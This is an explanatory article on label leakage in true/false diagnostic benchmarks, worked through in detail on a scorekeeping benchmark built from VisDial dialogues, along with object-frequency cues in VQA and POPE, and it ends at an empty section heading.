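# When the wording of a benchmark statement reveals whether it is true: finding label leakage and rebalancing it

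## True and false statements as test items, and how wording can leak the answer

A diagnostic benchmark is a set of items that tests whether an AI model has one particular ability, such as recognising objects in a photograph or keeping track of what two speakers have told each other. In many of these benchmarks, the model receives a statement and a context to check it against, and must answer true or false. The context can be a photograph, a dialogue, a text or a piece of evidence. A typical item consists of a photograph, the statement "there is a zebra", and a truth label, which is the answer that the benchmark's makers recorded as correct. Yes/no questions work the same way, since "Is there a zebra?" with the answer "yes" is equivalent to "there is a zebra" with the label "true".

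POPE, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2023, consists entirely of such items. It measures how often models that take images as input report objects that are not there. According to *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026), every item pairs an image with the question "Is there a {object} in the image?", and each of the benchmark's three versions has 3,000 questions, split evenly between yes and no answers.

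Rules can generate thousands of items like these, and a computer can score them. A score of 50% also clearly means that the model is guessing, but only if the statement by itself gives no hint of its label.

The wording of a test statement often helps predict whether it is true. A cue is a feature of the wording, such as the name of an object or a negation, that is more common in statements with one label than in those with the other. A benchmark has label leakage when cues make it possible to predict the truth label better than chance from the wording alone. A related problem in machine learning is data leakage, which Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, define as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and its target that arises from how people collected, sampled or processed the data. One of their examples is a model that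 predicts high blood pressure and has access to the patient's prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs. A medical researcher can fix this by deleting the prescription data. In a true-or-false benchmark, the model needs the statement in order to judge it, so the builder has to change which statements occur with which labels.

A shortcut is a model's use of a cue in place of the intended reasoning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved to other positions. Position was the cue, and relying on it was the shortcut. The distinction matters because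 a benchmark may contain many cues that a given model ignores, and you can't tell from the score alone whether the model used them.

To measure how much the wording reveals about the answer, researchers use a blind classifier, a model that receives the statement without its context. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) did this for tests in which a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained a classifier on only the second sentence, called the hypothesis, so the method is known as a "hypothesis-only baseline".

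Recent benchmarks vary widely in how much their text reveals the answer. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examines benchmarks in which a model must notice that an image does not contain the answer to a question. On two subsets of one such benchmark, a classifier that saw only the text separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 100% and 99.77%. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random item of one class above a random item of the other; guessing gives 50%.) The benchmark's makers had created the unanswerable items by removing answer options or filling in standard templates, which left traces in the text that the classifier could use. On the paper's own test set, a text-only classifier's AUROC was 48.05%, close to guessing. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a set of 522 visual tasks, also leaks little. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and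 videos and 6.6% without them. In the runs without them, it answered only four tasks correctly on all three attempts, and most of its other correct answers were lucky guesses on questions with two options.

### Leakage is not contamination

"Leak" can also mean that test items appeared in a model's training data, which is a separate problem usually called contamination. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, describe contamination as nearly inevitable now that developers train on almost all available text. They cite a finding that some models' accuracy was up to 13% lower on a newly written equivalent of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, than on GSM8K itself.

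Label leakage is present in a benchmark from the start, whereas contamination depends on what a particular model was trained on. Keeping the test items secret or writing new ones helps against memorised answers, but it doesn't remove cues in the wording, because new items produced by the same procedure carry the same cues.

The clearest evidence for this comes from medical imaging. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on the public part of ReXVQA, a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On the held-out test questions, it beat every frontier model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than ten per cent on average. The model predates ReXVQA by a year, so memory of the test items is a very unlikely explanation. It had learned how questions and answers go together in that benchmark.

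Both problems let a model succeed without the context, so telling them apart in an existing model takes some inference. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) reports that the vision-language model Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% without images on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, which was 17.9 points more than its underlying language model scored alone. The paper interprets the gap as a sign that test items had slipped into the later training on images and text. That is plausible, though the same training could also have taught the model patterns common to benchmarks of this sort.

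Asadi and colleagues also report that four frontier models kept 70–80% of their accuracy, on average, across six visual benchmarks when they received no images. Guessing accounts for part of this. On a test with four options, a model that scores 50% with images and 25% by guessing without them keeps half its accuracy even if nothing has leaked. But 70–80% is far too high for guessing alone to explain.

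### Equal numbers of true and false are not enough

Most builders know that they should have as many true items as false ones. Otherwise a model can score well by always giving the commoner answer. It is a necessary precaution, but a weak one, as an invented benchmark of 200 items with only two statements makes plain:

| Statement | Labelled true | Labelled false |
|---|---|---|
| "there is a zebra" | 90 | 10 |
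| "there is a toaster" | 10 | 90 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The 200 items are evenly split between true and false, but a guesser that never looks at a photograph can get 180 of them right by answering "true" to every statement about a zebra and "false" to every statement about a toaster. A model's score of 90% on this benchmark therefore doesn't show whether it can recognize what is in the photographs.

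Real benchmarks can be as lopsided. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked at questions in CV-Bench that ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that involved them, while bookcases were the closer object in none of their 42 questions.

POPE shows that a carefully balanced benchmark can still leak answers through the objects its questions name. According to *RePOPE* (2025), the most common form of the benchmark uses 500 photographs and asks six questions about each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. This balances "yes" and "no" answers for every image and for the whole set, but not necessarily for each object. In the version that picks absent objects at random, 1,500 "no" questions are spread over 80 kinds of object, or about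 19 for each. An object that appears in only three of the photographs can be the subject of at most three "yes" questions, so "no" is the right answer for that object roughly 19 times out of 22.

Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015) drew the distinction early, in *Yin and Yang*. They studied the yes/no questions in VQA, a large collection of questions about images, and found an overall imbalance: "yes" was the correct answer to 68% of them. But a network given only the questions got more than 78% right, and the extra ten points came from differences between questions. Equal numbers of yes and no answers would have removed only the advantage that came from the overall imbalance. They concluded that "each particular question" has to be unbiased too.

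The best score that a blind guesser can reach has an exact formula. Write P(s) for the share of items that carry the statement s, and P(true | s) for the share of those items whose label is true. A blind guesser sees only s, so it has to treat all items with the same statement alike. If it answers "true", it is right on a fraction P(true | s) of them, and if it answers "false", on a fraction P(false | s). It does best by choosing the larger. Adding up over all statements gives

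best blind accuracy = Σₛ P(s) × max[ P(true | s), P(false | s) ]

For the zebras and toasters this is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9. Since the two probabilities add up to one, the larger always equals 0.5 plus the distance of P(true | s) from 0.5, and so the formula can also take this form:

best blind accuracy = 0.5 + Σₛ P(s) × | P(true | s) − 0.5 |

The sum on the right is the leakage. None of its terms can be negative, so an excess of true zebra statements can't cancel an excess of false toaster statements, as it does in the overall totals, making them look fine. The leakage is zero only when every term is zero, so the builder's goal is P(true | s) = 0.5 for every statement s in the benchmark.

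Once a benchmark meets that goal, no function of the wording can beat chance. Suppose a guesser answers "true" to the statement s with probability q, computed from s by any method, from counting letters to running a huge language model. Its expected accuracy on s is q × 0.5 + (1 − q) × 0.5, which is 0.5 whatever q is. This holds for every statement, so it holds for the whole set. Every cue is also harmless, because the statements that share it are each true half the time. Madureira and Schlangen (2022), in *Can Visual Dialogue Models Do Scorekeeping?*, adopted this rule for the training set of a test on dialogues about images.

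When people write the statements freely, each one usually occurs only once. Counting then gives a P(true | s) of 0 or 1 for every statement, and the formula returns 100%, a score that a guesser could reach only with the answer key. Without the key, a guesser can exploit only what the statements have in common, so builders of such benchmarks tend to work with features of the wording. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) state the goal that each label should be equally likely given any single feature, such as the presence of a certain word. In their example, the word "amazing" should not by itself indicate that a film review is favourable.

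Balancing the labels for each word is a weaker goal than balancing them for every statement. Take four statements in equal numbers: "there is a zebra" (always true), "there is no zebra" (always false), "there is a toaster" (always false) and "there is no toaster" (always true). "Zebra", "toaster" and "no" each occur equally often with both labels. No single word predicts the label, but a guesser that sees only the statements and looks at pairs of words scores 100%. No combination of words should determine the answer when the context is hidden. Gardner and colleagues have no reason to forbid such combinations because they consider a model's complete input, where some combination of features has to determine the answer.

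### Statements about a context and statements about the world

Whether "there is a zebra" is true depends on the photograph, so nobody can work it out from the sentence alone. When statements depend on a supplied context like this, any better-than-chance accuracy without that context is leakage, whatever its source. Brown and colleagues likewise count any pattern that makes the image unnecessary as a shortcut, including general knowledge. For example, a model can answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" from what it has read about refrigerators.

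The stricter view seems to me the right one for a benchmark builder, even though knowing the usual size of a refrigerator is hardly cheating. The score is supposed to be evidence of one ability, and if that ability is reading a picture, a correct answer from memory is no evidence of it. Poliak and colleagues were more lenient. One of their datasets contains statements such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", and their blind classifier judged 86.57% of its test items correctly, against 65.44% for always giving the more common label. They accept that drawing on regularities of the real world is "not strictly wrong" as language understanding, but they find the items that require the context more interesting.

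Other benchmarks contain statements about the world with no context, such as "Paris is the capital of France". Here the blind classifier sees everything the test provides, and the test is meant to measure knowledge. The goal of P(true | s) = 0.5 makes no sense for such a statement because its label is always the same. Only stylistic cues count as leakage, such as true statements being longer than false ones, or false ones containing "never" more often. A builder can require that these features not predict the label.

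A classifier that sees only a claim may draw on knowledge stored in its weights or on patterns in how people constructed the claims, as *FactGenius* (2024) notes, and its accuracy alone doesn't show which. *Automated Fact Checking* (2018) attributes the predictions of systems trained only on the text of claims to surface patterns of writing, not the state of the world. That was a fair assumption in 2018, but it no longer holds for large language models, which store a great deal of factual knowledge. One way to rule out knowledge is to use a classifier too simple to store any. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) did this with a decision tree that could reach 79.6% on TruthfulQA with the questions hidden. Model size offers another hint. Brown and colleagues found that blind scores on MMMU rose as the language model grew, which is consistent with the use of knowledge, but stayed flat on VSI-Bench,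 a benchmark of template-generated spatial questions about videos.

Fact-checking benchmarks that supply evidence fall between the two kinds. The claims are about the world, and the model is supposed to judge them by the evidence, but it may remember the answer instead. Poliak and colleagues cite an older view that the question of whether a text supports a statement only arises when the statement is not already a known fact. A builder who wants to test the reading of evidence can therefore use claims that no model could know beforehand, such as claims about an invented company. The label then depends only on the supplied text, and the goal of 0.5 for every statement applies again.

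## A worked case: statements generated from dialogues about images

Getting a real benchmark to P(true | s) = 0.5 takes several steps, and one step can partly undo another. Madureira and Schlangen, for example, generated statements by rule, found two kinds of cue in them, removed one kind from their training set and reported that the other remained. Their appendix gives enough counts to check the repairs by hand.

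Madureira and Schlangen tested whether AI models trained on dialogues keep track of what the speakers have established so far. People do this in conversation, and the philosopher David Lewis called it scorekeeping. If you tell a friend on the phone about a dog outside your window and the friend asks what colour it is, you can't sensibly reply "What dog?", because your first remark committed you to there being one.

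### The dialogues and the four classes

The dialogues come from VisDial, which Das, Kottur and colleagues built by pairing crowdworkers in a live chat (*Visual Dialog*, 2016). The answerer saw a photograph with a one-line caption. The questioner saw only the caption and asked ten questions to imagine the scene. The first large release covers about 123,000 photographs and 1.2 million question-answer pairs. Since the questioners couldn't see the photographs, they often asked about things that weren't there, and only 46.96% of the yes/no answers were "yes".

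Madureira and Schlangen count the caption as turn 0 and the ten question-answer pairs as turns 1 to 10. They assume that the answerer doesn't lie, that the questioner never asks for something already known, and that a fact becomes common knowledge as soon as the answerer discloses it. They admit that the last assumption is an idealisation, because people misunderstand each other. The truth labels are based on what the answerer said, so "there are no people" counts as true even if the answerer said so because they overlooked a man in the background.

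A set of 34 rules turns the dialogues into statements. Some rules look for particular words, such as a question that begins with "what color is" and an answer that contains a colour. Others look for patterns of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. Whenever a rule fits a turn, it produces an entailment, which follows from the turn and is true, and a contradiction, which negates the entailment and is false. The turn that supplied them is the manipulated turn. These examples are from the appendix:

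| Manipulated turn | Entailment (true) | Contradiction (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Caption about a black cat on a bench | "one can see a black cat" | "one cannot see a black cat" |
| "do you see a stove?", answered "yes" | "one can see a stove" | "one cannot see any stove" |
| "are there any people?", answered "no" | "there are no people" | "there are people" |
| "what color is the dog?", answered "whitish tan" | "the dog is tan" | "the dog is not tan" |

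Most of the rules handle polar questions, which call for a yes or a no. Many turns fit no rule and yield no statement. Before applying the rules, Madureira and Schlangen ran a program that replaces pronouns with the things they refer to. Afterwards they removed statements that still contained a pronoun other than "it" or had more than 15 tokens (words and punctuation marks). Some of the remaining statements are ungrammatical, such as "the cat is not sleep" and "there is a sunshine". Madureira and Schlangen warn that the rules may have left other patterns in the wording that a classifier could pick up.

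Every pair contains one true and one false statement, so exactly half of all statements are true, whatever the dialogues are about. As the zebra and toaster examples showed, this overall balance does little to prevent label leakage.

Each statement also has a status that can change during the dialogue. Suppose the questioner asks about the stove at turn 4. Until then, only the answerer knows whether there is one, so "one can see a stove" is "true, private" at turns 0 to 3. From turn 4 to turn 10 both people know, and the statement is "true, shared". Its contradiction moves from "false, private" to "false, shared" at the same turn. A statement from a caption is shared from the start.

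Madureira and Schlangen used three pairs of dialogue models that other researchers had trained on VisDial, each pair with one model for the questioner and one for the answerer. They ran each model up to a given turn and, instead of asking it about the statement, read out its internal state, a list of 512 numbers that represents the dialogue so far and, for the answerer, the photograph. A small neural network then predicted the statement's class from those numbers and a numerical encoding of the statement. If it predicts the class correctly, the dialogue model's state must contain the necessary information, unless the statement already did.

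### How the statements gave away truth and timing

In preliminary experiments, Madureira and Schlangen noticed that the statements revealed their truth labels. "There is a zebra" is often labelled true because many photographs in the collection show zebras. It is labelled false only when a questioner asks about a zebra unprompted and the answer is "no", which seldom happens.

Open questions leave a stronger cue than polar ones. "What color is the dog?" can only produce a true statement that the dog is a certain color and a false one that it isn't, so every negation from such a question is false. The caption rule has the same flaw, because captions describe what is in a photograph. "One cannot see a black cat" can only come from a caption that mentions a black cat, so it is false. A classifier that labels negations false and all other statements true therefore gets every statement from captions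 and open questions right without any context.

The second leak concerns the private/shared status. Caption statements are shared at every turn, so a classifier can get their status right just by recognising them. Statements from later turns usually come up at different points in the dialogue. According to Das and colleagues, people asking questions in VisDial generally start with the things in the caption, move on to their parts and attributes, and then ask about the setting, the weather and what else is in the image. A statement about the main object's attributes will therefore often be shared by the middle of the dialogue, while one about an unrelated object will often still be private. Madureira and Schlangen found such skewed distributions over the turns for individual statements.

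The turn number is also a cue, though it isn't part of the wording. If statements come equally often from all eleven turns, 1/11 of them are shared at turn 0, 2/11 at turn 1, and so on until all are shared at turn 10. A classifier given only the turn number would do best to answer "private" up to turn 4 and "shared" from turn 5, and would be right in 91 of 121 cases (75.2%) over the whole dialogue. Madureira and Schlangen therefore report their main results at turn 5 alone, where the turn number helps least.

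### Cutting the captions

The first repair dealt with captions, from which the rules produced far more statements than from any other turn. Madureira and Schlangen kept a random 15% of the caption pairs in all parts of the dataset. The paper doesn't give the counts before the cut, but invented ones show how it works. Suppose there are 100,000 pairs from captions and 8,000 from each of the ten other turns:

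| | Caption pairs | Other pairs | Captions' share | Shared at turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 100,000 | 80,000 | 55.6% | 77.8% |
| After keeping 15% | 15,000 | 80,000 | 15.8% | 57.9% |
| If all turns were equal | 8,000 | 80,000 | 9.1% | 54.5% |

The last column gives the share of pairs that come from turns 0 to 5, which both people know about once turn 5 is over. If every turn had the same number of pairs, this share would be 6 out of 11, or 54.5%. Before the cut, always answering "shared" at turn 5 would have scored 77.8%. After the cut, it scores 57.9%, which is much closer to 54.5%. In this example, keeping 8% of the caption pairs would have made the turns exactly equal.

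Madureira and Schlangen report that the split between private and shared statements at turn 5 is "around 44.5/55.5", close to the 5/11 and 6/11 expected if each turn were the manipulated turn equally often. Their class counts suggest that this split doesn't describe the training set. With equally frequent turns, 54.5% of all cases over the whole dialogue would be shared. The figure is 54.1% in the validation set (the data for choosing between versions of the classifier) but 47.8% in the training set. That puts the average manipulated turn in the training set at about 5.7 instead of 5, so private statements were probably the majority at turn 5.

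The likely reason is the next repair, which Madureira and Schlangen applied only to the training set. It removes statements that never occur with the opposite label, and caption statements are especially likely to be removed. Cutting the captions and then matching on truth therefore removed caption statements in both steps. A builder who combines several repairs should count the statements again after the last one.

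### Matching true and false occurrences

To remove the truth cue, Madureira and Schlangen sampled the training set so that every statement appears as often with the label "true" as with the label "false", in different dialogues. They also capped each statement at 1,000 true and 1,000 false occurrences. Again with invented counts:

| Statement | True before | False before | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
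| "there is a zebra" | 90 | 10 | 10 true, 10 false |
| "the dog is not tan" | 0 | 40 | none |
| "it is sunny" | 5,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 true, 1,000 false |

The cap keeps very common statements, such as "it is sunny" or "the photo is in color", from dominating training. It does not reduce leakage, since the labels would be just as balanced without it.

Matching removes "The dog is not tan" because an open question about the dog's colour can never produce it as a true statement. It could stay only if another questioner had asked "is the dog tan?" and the answer was "no". Statements from captions and open questions often lack a counterpart with the opposite label, so they make up only 6.84% of the training set, compared with 28.16% of the unmatched validation set.

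The matching also determines how many statements come from "no" answers. An affirmative statement such as "there is a zebra" is true if it comes from a caption, an open question or a "yes" answer, and false if it comes from a "no" answer. For a negated statement, the reverse holds. If every statement has as many true as false occurrences, half of all occurrences must come from "no" answers, and in the training set 49.97% do.

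The training set has 3.61 statements per dialogue, against 11.65 in the validation set, so this precise matching and capping removed roughly two thirds of the material. The remaining 344,988 statements, each combined with all eleven turns of its dialogue, still gave almost 3.8 million training cases. The same treatment might leave a smaller benchmark with too little data.

### What the classifier scored without the dialogue

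To find out what the statements still revealed, Madureira and Schlangen trained the same network with the dialogue information replaced, in one version by random numbers and in another by zeros. These controls serve as blind classifiers. The table gives accuracy in per cent at turn 5 for the three answerer models, with the zeros as the control:

| Task | Test, with dialogue | Test, control | Validation, with dialogue | Validation, control |
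|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 72.4–73.1 | 50.7 | 70.3–70.5 | 50.8 |
| Private or shared | 77.1–77.3 | 62.7–62.9 | 76.0–77.2 | 63.9 |
| All four classes | 61.3–62.4 | 37.2–37.4 | 57.3–58.0 | 37.4–37.6 |

The repair worked for truth. The control learned almost nothing from the statements, so the roughly 20 points above it must come from the dialogue models. The leak remains for timing, where the control scores 13 or 14 points above chance. Madureira and Schlangen acknowledge this and explain that this bias is harder to counterbalance.

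The test figures for timing need care because VisDial's test dialogues stop at varying points before turn 10. At turn 5, all the statements from a dialogue that stops there are shared, compared with six tenths of those from a dialogue that stops at turn 9. If all lengths are equally common and each turn yields the same number of statements, about 75% of the test statements are shared at turn 5. This estimate is probably close, because the same assumptions predict that 57.0% are shared over all turns, and the actual figure is 57.1%. A guesser that always answers "shared" would then score about 75% on the test set at turn 5, nearly as much as the network that had the dialogue and far more than the control.

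The validation set is better for this comparison because its dialogues are complete. On that set, always answering "shared" should score about 55%, the control scores 64%, and the network with the dialogue scores 76% or 77%. So the wording adds about nine points, and the dialogue adds another twelve or thirteen.

The four-class task points to a leak that neither of the simpler tasks reveals. On the validation set, the control is right about truth 50.8% of the time and about timing 63.9% of the time. If truth and timing were unrelated for any given statement, it should get both right about 32% of the time, but it does so 37.5% of the time. So the wording must also help to predict combinations of truth and timing. A plausible explanation is that "there is a zebra" tends to be true when it comes from an early turn of a dialogue about zebras, and false when it comes from a late question by someone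 looking for more animals. Matching each true occurrence with a false one from the same turn would remove this pattern.

The controls may also understate the leaks slightly. According to the paper, the dialogue information was replaced with zeros only in the training set. If the network then received real dialogue information during testing, that input passed through weights that training on zeros had left at their random starting values, which would add noise and lower the score. A blind classifier should not receive the context in either training or testing.

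One of the paper's reviewers questioned whether the timing cue is a flaw, since real dialogues follow this pattern and people probably use it too. Dialogues do follow it, but the test is supposed to show whether a model has registered what these two people have said to each other, and knowing that weather usually comes up late is not evidence of that.

The builder could balance the timing fairly simply, though the paper doesn't try this, by dropping the caption statements and testing each remaining statement twice, once just before its manipulated turn and once just after. Each statement would then be private in one test and shared in the other, so its wording alone would reveal nothing about its status. The turn number would also reveal little, except at the two ends of the dialogue. A network that used both the turn number and the usual timing of a statement might keep a small advantage.

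### Human scores and inconsistent predictions

Three student assistants did the same task on a random sample of 94 cases from different test dialogues and different turns. On average, they were right 94.32% of the time about truth, 97.51% about timing and 91.84% about all four classes. On the same sample, the networks that used the answerer models scored 66–72%, 73–78% and 50–52%, respectively. With only 94 cases, differences of a few points between the models are not meaningful, but the gap between the models and the students is far too large to be due to sampling. The students' accuracy also shows that people can understand the generated statements, even though some are clumsy.

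Madureira and Schlangen also checked whether the network's predictions were consistent within a dialogue. For 60.32% of the statements, the network switched from "private" to "shared" at the correct turn, but for only 38.24% was this the only switch. In other cases it switched back and forth between the two labels. The true/false prediction stayed the same throughout the dialogue for only 44.50% of the statements, although the truth label never changes. Sometimes the network gave a statement and its negation the same truth value.

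Checks like these require nothing extra when the statements come in pairs, but some are easy to pass with a shortcut. A blind classifier's true/false prediction for a statement stays the same throughout a dialogue because its input doesn't change. A classifier that labels all affirmative statements true and all negated ones false would never give a pair contradictory labels. The switch from private to shared is a better check because a blind classifier can't make it.

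On the four-class task, the network was right 67.69% of the time for statements that also occur in the training set and 53.11% of the time for new ones. The matching had balanced the truth labels of the repeated statements, so those labels can't explain the gap. But the network could have learned the statements' typical timing, so the timing leak may explain part of it.

Madureira and Schlangen suspect that the dialogue models keep score so poorly because their original training gave them little reason to do it. Results on VisDial's own test, in which a model ranks 100 candidate answers to a question, support this. One of Das and colleagues' models, which saw neither the photograph nor the earlier dialogue, ranked the human's answer first 41.24% of the time. Their best model, which saw both, did so 45.55% of the time. *A Revised Generative Evaluation of Visual Dialogue* (2020) also cites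 evidence that models can do well on this ranking by exploiting biases in the dataset. A model that can do this well from the question alone gains little from keeping track of what the speakers have established.

### A balanced training set and an unbalanced test set

Madureira and Schlangen matched only the training set on truth. The validation and test sets kept their natural distribution, and the leak is still there. This is the share of statements from each source, in per cent:

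| Source of the statement | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polar question answered positively | 43.17 | 32.73 | 31.35 |
| Polar question answered negatively | 49.97 | 39.09 | 31.44 |
| Open question or caption | 6.84 | 28.16 | 37.19 |

A rule that labels affirmative statements true and negated ones false is right about statements from the first and third rows and wrong about those from the second. It scores 50.0% on the training set, so adopting it would not have helped the network during training, but it scores 60.9% on the validation set and 68.5% on the test set. Over all turns of the test set, the network that had the dialogue scored about 71% on truth, only slightly more than this rule, which uses neither the dialogue nor the photograph.

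The 71% is still meaningful for the study's own network. The network could only have learned to label negations false from the training set, where half of them are true. The control confirms this, because it scored 50.7% on the test set and would have scored close to 68.5% if it had learned the rule.

The test set offers no such protection against a model that already relies on the cue. A classifier trained on unmatched statements from the same rules could score close to 70% without looking at the context, and so could a large language model that tends to accept affirmative sentences and reject negated ones. A score of 71% would be good evidence of ability for a network trained on the balanced set, but almost none for either of these models. This matters more now than it did in 2022, because researchers commonly test models they didn't train, and balancing the training set has no effect on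 a model that isn't trained on it.

Matching the test set in the same way would have meant removing at least 79.63% of its 19,183 different statements, because these occur in only one dialogue and so can't be true in one and false in another. The remaining fifth of the statements occur more often and account for about 29,700 of the 44,954 test items. Not all of those items could be paired with one that has the opposite label, but a matched subset of several thousand seems feasible, and a builder could report the score on it alongside the score on the full set.

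An easier option is to leave out the statements from captions and open questions. This keeps 62.8% of the test set, with nearly equal numbers of statements from positive and negative answers, and reduces the accuracy of guessing from negation to 49.9%. Cues in particular objects, such as the zebra, would remain, and the benchmark would no longer cover questions about things like colours. But this option requires no new data and removes the cue that is easiest to exploit.

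### Later versions of the task

Madureira and Schlangen returned to scorekeeping a year later in a form that avoids several of these problems. *clembench* (Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues, 2023), which they co-wrote, is a collection of games for language models, including one called "private/shared". The model plays, for example, a customer who tells a travel agent about a planned trip, one detail at a time. Before the agent's first question and after each of the model's answers, a program prompts the model to say whether the agent already knows each detail, such as the destination. The game involves no photograph, and the program controls the order of the agent's questions, so the correct answer is always known.

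A game with n details has n + 1 rounds of such questions. None of the details are shared in the first round, one is shared in the second, and all n are shared in the last. Adding up 0 + 1 + … + n gives n(n + 1)/2 shared cases out of n(n + 1), which is exactly half. The agent asks for the details in a random order in each game, so no detail tends to come early or late, and the wording of a question gives no systematic hint. With only ten games for each of five settings, the balance for a single detail is approximate.

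The round number still helps. In a game with five details, a guesser that answers "private" in the first three rounds and "shared" in the last three is right 80% of the time. Chalamalasetti and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa corrects for the even split between the two answers but not for knowledge of the round, so the guesser still gets 0.6. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.57 in the travel game, slightly below the guesser. The paper also reports accuracy in the middle round, as the 2022 study did for turn 5. In that round of the travel game, GPT-3.5 reached 73%, against 60% for the guesser, so it probably kept some track of the conversation. GPT-4's average kappa was between 0.73 and 0.97 depending on the setting, and its usual mistake was to treat details as private after it had disclosed them.

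Researchers have also used the game to test newer models. In *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025) found that Llama's 70-billion-parameter model outperformed the 8-billion one by a large margin, wider than on two standard question-answering benchmarks. But two models of about 70 billion parameters from different developers also performed very differently, so size is only part of the explanation.

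A related task has the same two difficulties, uneven labels and a cue in the timing. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2026) uses dialogues in which one person guides another along a route and their maps differ slightly. The model must say whether both people currently take an expression such as "the parked van" to mean the same landmark. The correct answer is "yes" in 72.1% of 13,077 cases. Given both maps and the whole dialogue up to that stage of the route, Qwen3-VL-8B, the best of the five models tested, scored 73.7%, hardly more than it would have scored by always answering "yes".

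Li and colleagues therefore also report the accuracy for each answer separately. With both maps, the model recognised 82.2% of the matches and 51.8% of the mismatches. With only the guide's map, its overall accuracy rose to 75.6%, but it recognised only 43.6% of the mismatches, which were the study's main concern. A reader who saw only the overall accuracy would have concluded that removing a map improved the model's performance.

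The model also said "yes" more often about landmarks that came up repeatedly. With both maps, the rate rose from 54.9% for landmarks mentioned once to 78.9% for those mentioned nine times or more. The two people usually do agree by the later mentions, so a model gains accuracy by answering "yes" more often as the dialogue goes on. The model said "yes" much less often when Li and colleagues gave it blank maps or maps with the wrong landmarks. But it had the dialogue in every condition, so it remains unclear how well a classifier could do from the expression and the number of earlier mentions alone.

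## How the making of statements ties wording to truth

In the dialogue benchmark, the wording "There is a zebra" suggested that the statement was true, because questioners seldom mentioned zebras that weren't there. Other benchmarks leak labels for similar reasons. A cue appears when the person, rule or model that determines a statement's wording has access to the label or to information correlated with it. To remove the cue, a builder has to find the step that introduced it.

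### People ask about what they can see

The workers who wrote the questions for VQA looked at the image as they wrote, and their task was to stump a smart robot. People who can see the image tend to ask about things in it rather than things that are absent, which researchers call visual priming bias. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) report, for example, that people asked whether a picture contained a clock tower only when it did.

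For VQA questions that begin with "Do you see a", answering "yes" without reading any further scored 87%. This helps explain the 78% that Zhang and colleagues report for a network given only VQA's yes/no questions, without the images. (VQA's scoring is slightly generous, because an answer gets full credit if three of ten people gave it.) Both figures describe the first version of VQA, and Goyal and colleagues built a more balanced one in response.

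Priming can also favour "no". The answer to questions starting with "Is there a clock" was "yes" 98% of the time, but for "Is the man standing" it was "no" 69% of the time. Perhaps people thought of asking about standing mostly when they saw a man sitting down.

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 images contain a clock, and that people ask about a clock in 10% of the images that have one but in only 0.1% of the others. That makes 50 questions with the answer "yes" and 9 or 10 with the answer "no", so "yes" is right about 84% of the time. If the same people couldn't see the images, they would ask about clocks equally often in both cases, and "yes" would be right only 5% of the time. Hiding the images therefore removes the priming, but the share of "yes" answers then matches the share of images that contain a clock, not 50%.

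Das and colleagues hid the image from the questioner in VisDial to give the questioner a reason to ask, and to reflect real uses in which a person relies on a machine to describe a scene. In a trial run, they showed questioners a heavily blurred image, but this led to questions like "What is the pink patch at the bottom right?" They used a one-line caption instead. By their count, 61.40% of the yes/no answers in VQA are "yes", compared with just under 47% in VisDial.

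Das and colleagues write in one place that VisDial lacks the bias and in another that the bias "is reduced". The weaker claim is right, because the questioner still learns a good deal about the image from the caption. For example, a questioner who has read about an elephant walking away from a pool asks "Is there only 1 elephant?" If the caption mentions a kitchen, the questioner asks about a stove, which is probably there.

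### Common objects are usually there

The frequency of objects provides cues even when a program writes all the statements. Suppose the program has a list of 80 types of object, and every image contains exactly four of them. For each image, the program makes one true statement about an object drawn at random from the four present and one false statement about an object drawn at random from the 76 absent, so half of the statements are true.

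Let f be the share of images that contain a certain object. The program names the object truly in f/4 of the images and falsely in (1 − f)/76 of them, so the chance that a statement naming it is true is

P(true | object) = (f/4) / [ f/4 + (1 − f)/76 ] = 19f / (1 + 18f)

For 10,000 images, this gives:

| Share of images with the object | True statements | False statements | True when named |
|---|---|---|---|
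| 50% | 1,250 | 66 | 95% |
| 20% | 500 | 105 | 83% |
| 5% | 125 | 125 | 50% |
| 1% | 25 | 130 | 16% |

Only an object of exactly average frequency (4 out of 80, or 5%) is free of leakage. Leakage across the whole benchmark can be large. If four objects are each in half of the images and the other 76 are all equally rare, guessing "true" for the four common objects and "false" for the rest scores 74%.

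The builder can prevent this by giving each object a quota. If the program truthfully names an object in 1,250 images, it should also falsely name that object in 1,250 images that lack it. The quotas add up to one false statement per image, so the benchmark stays the same size. The method fails only for an object in more than 80% of the images, because too few images lack it. The builder then has to drop some of the true statements about that object.

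### Choosing absent objects that a model might expect

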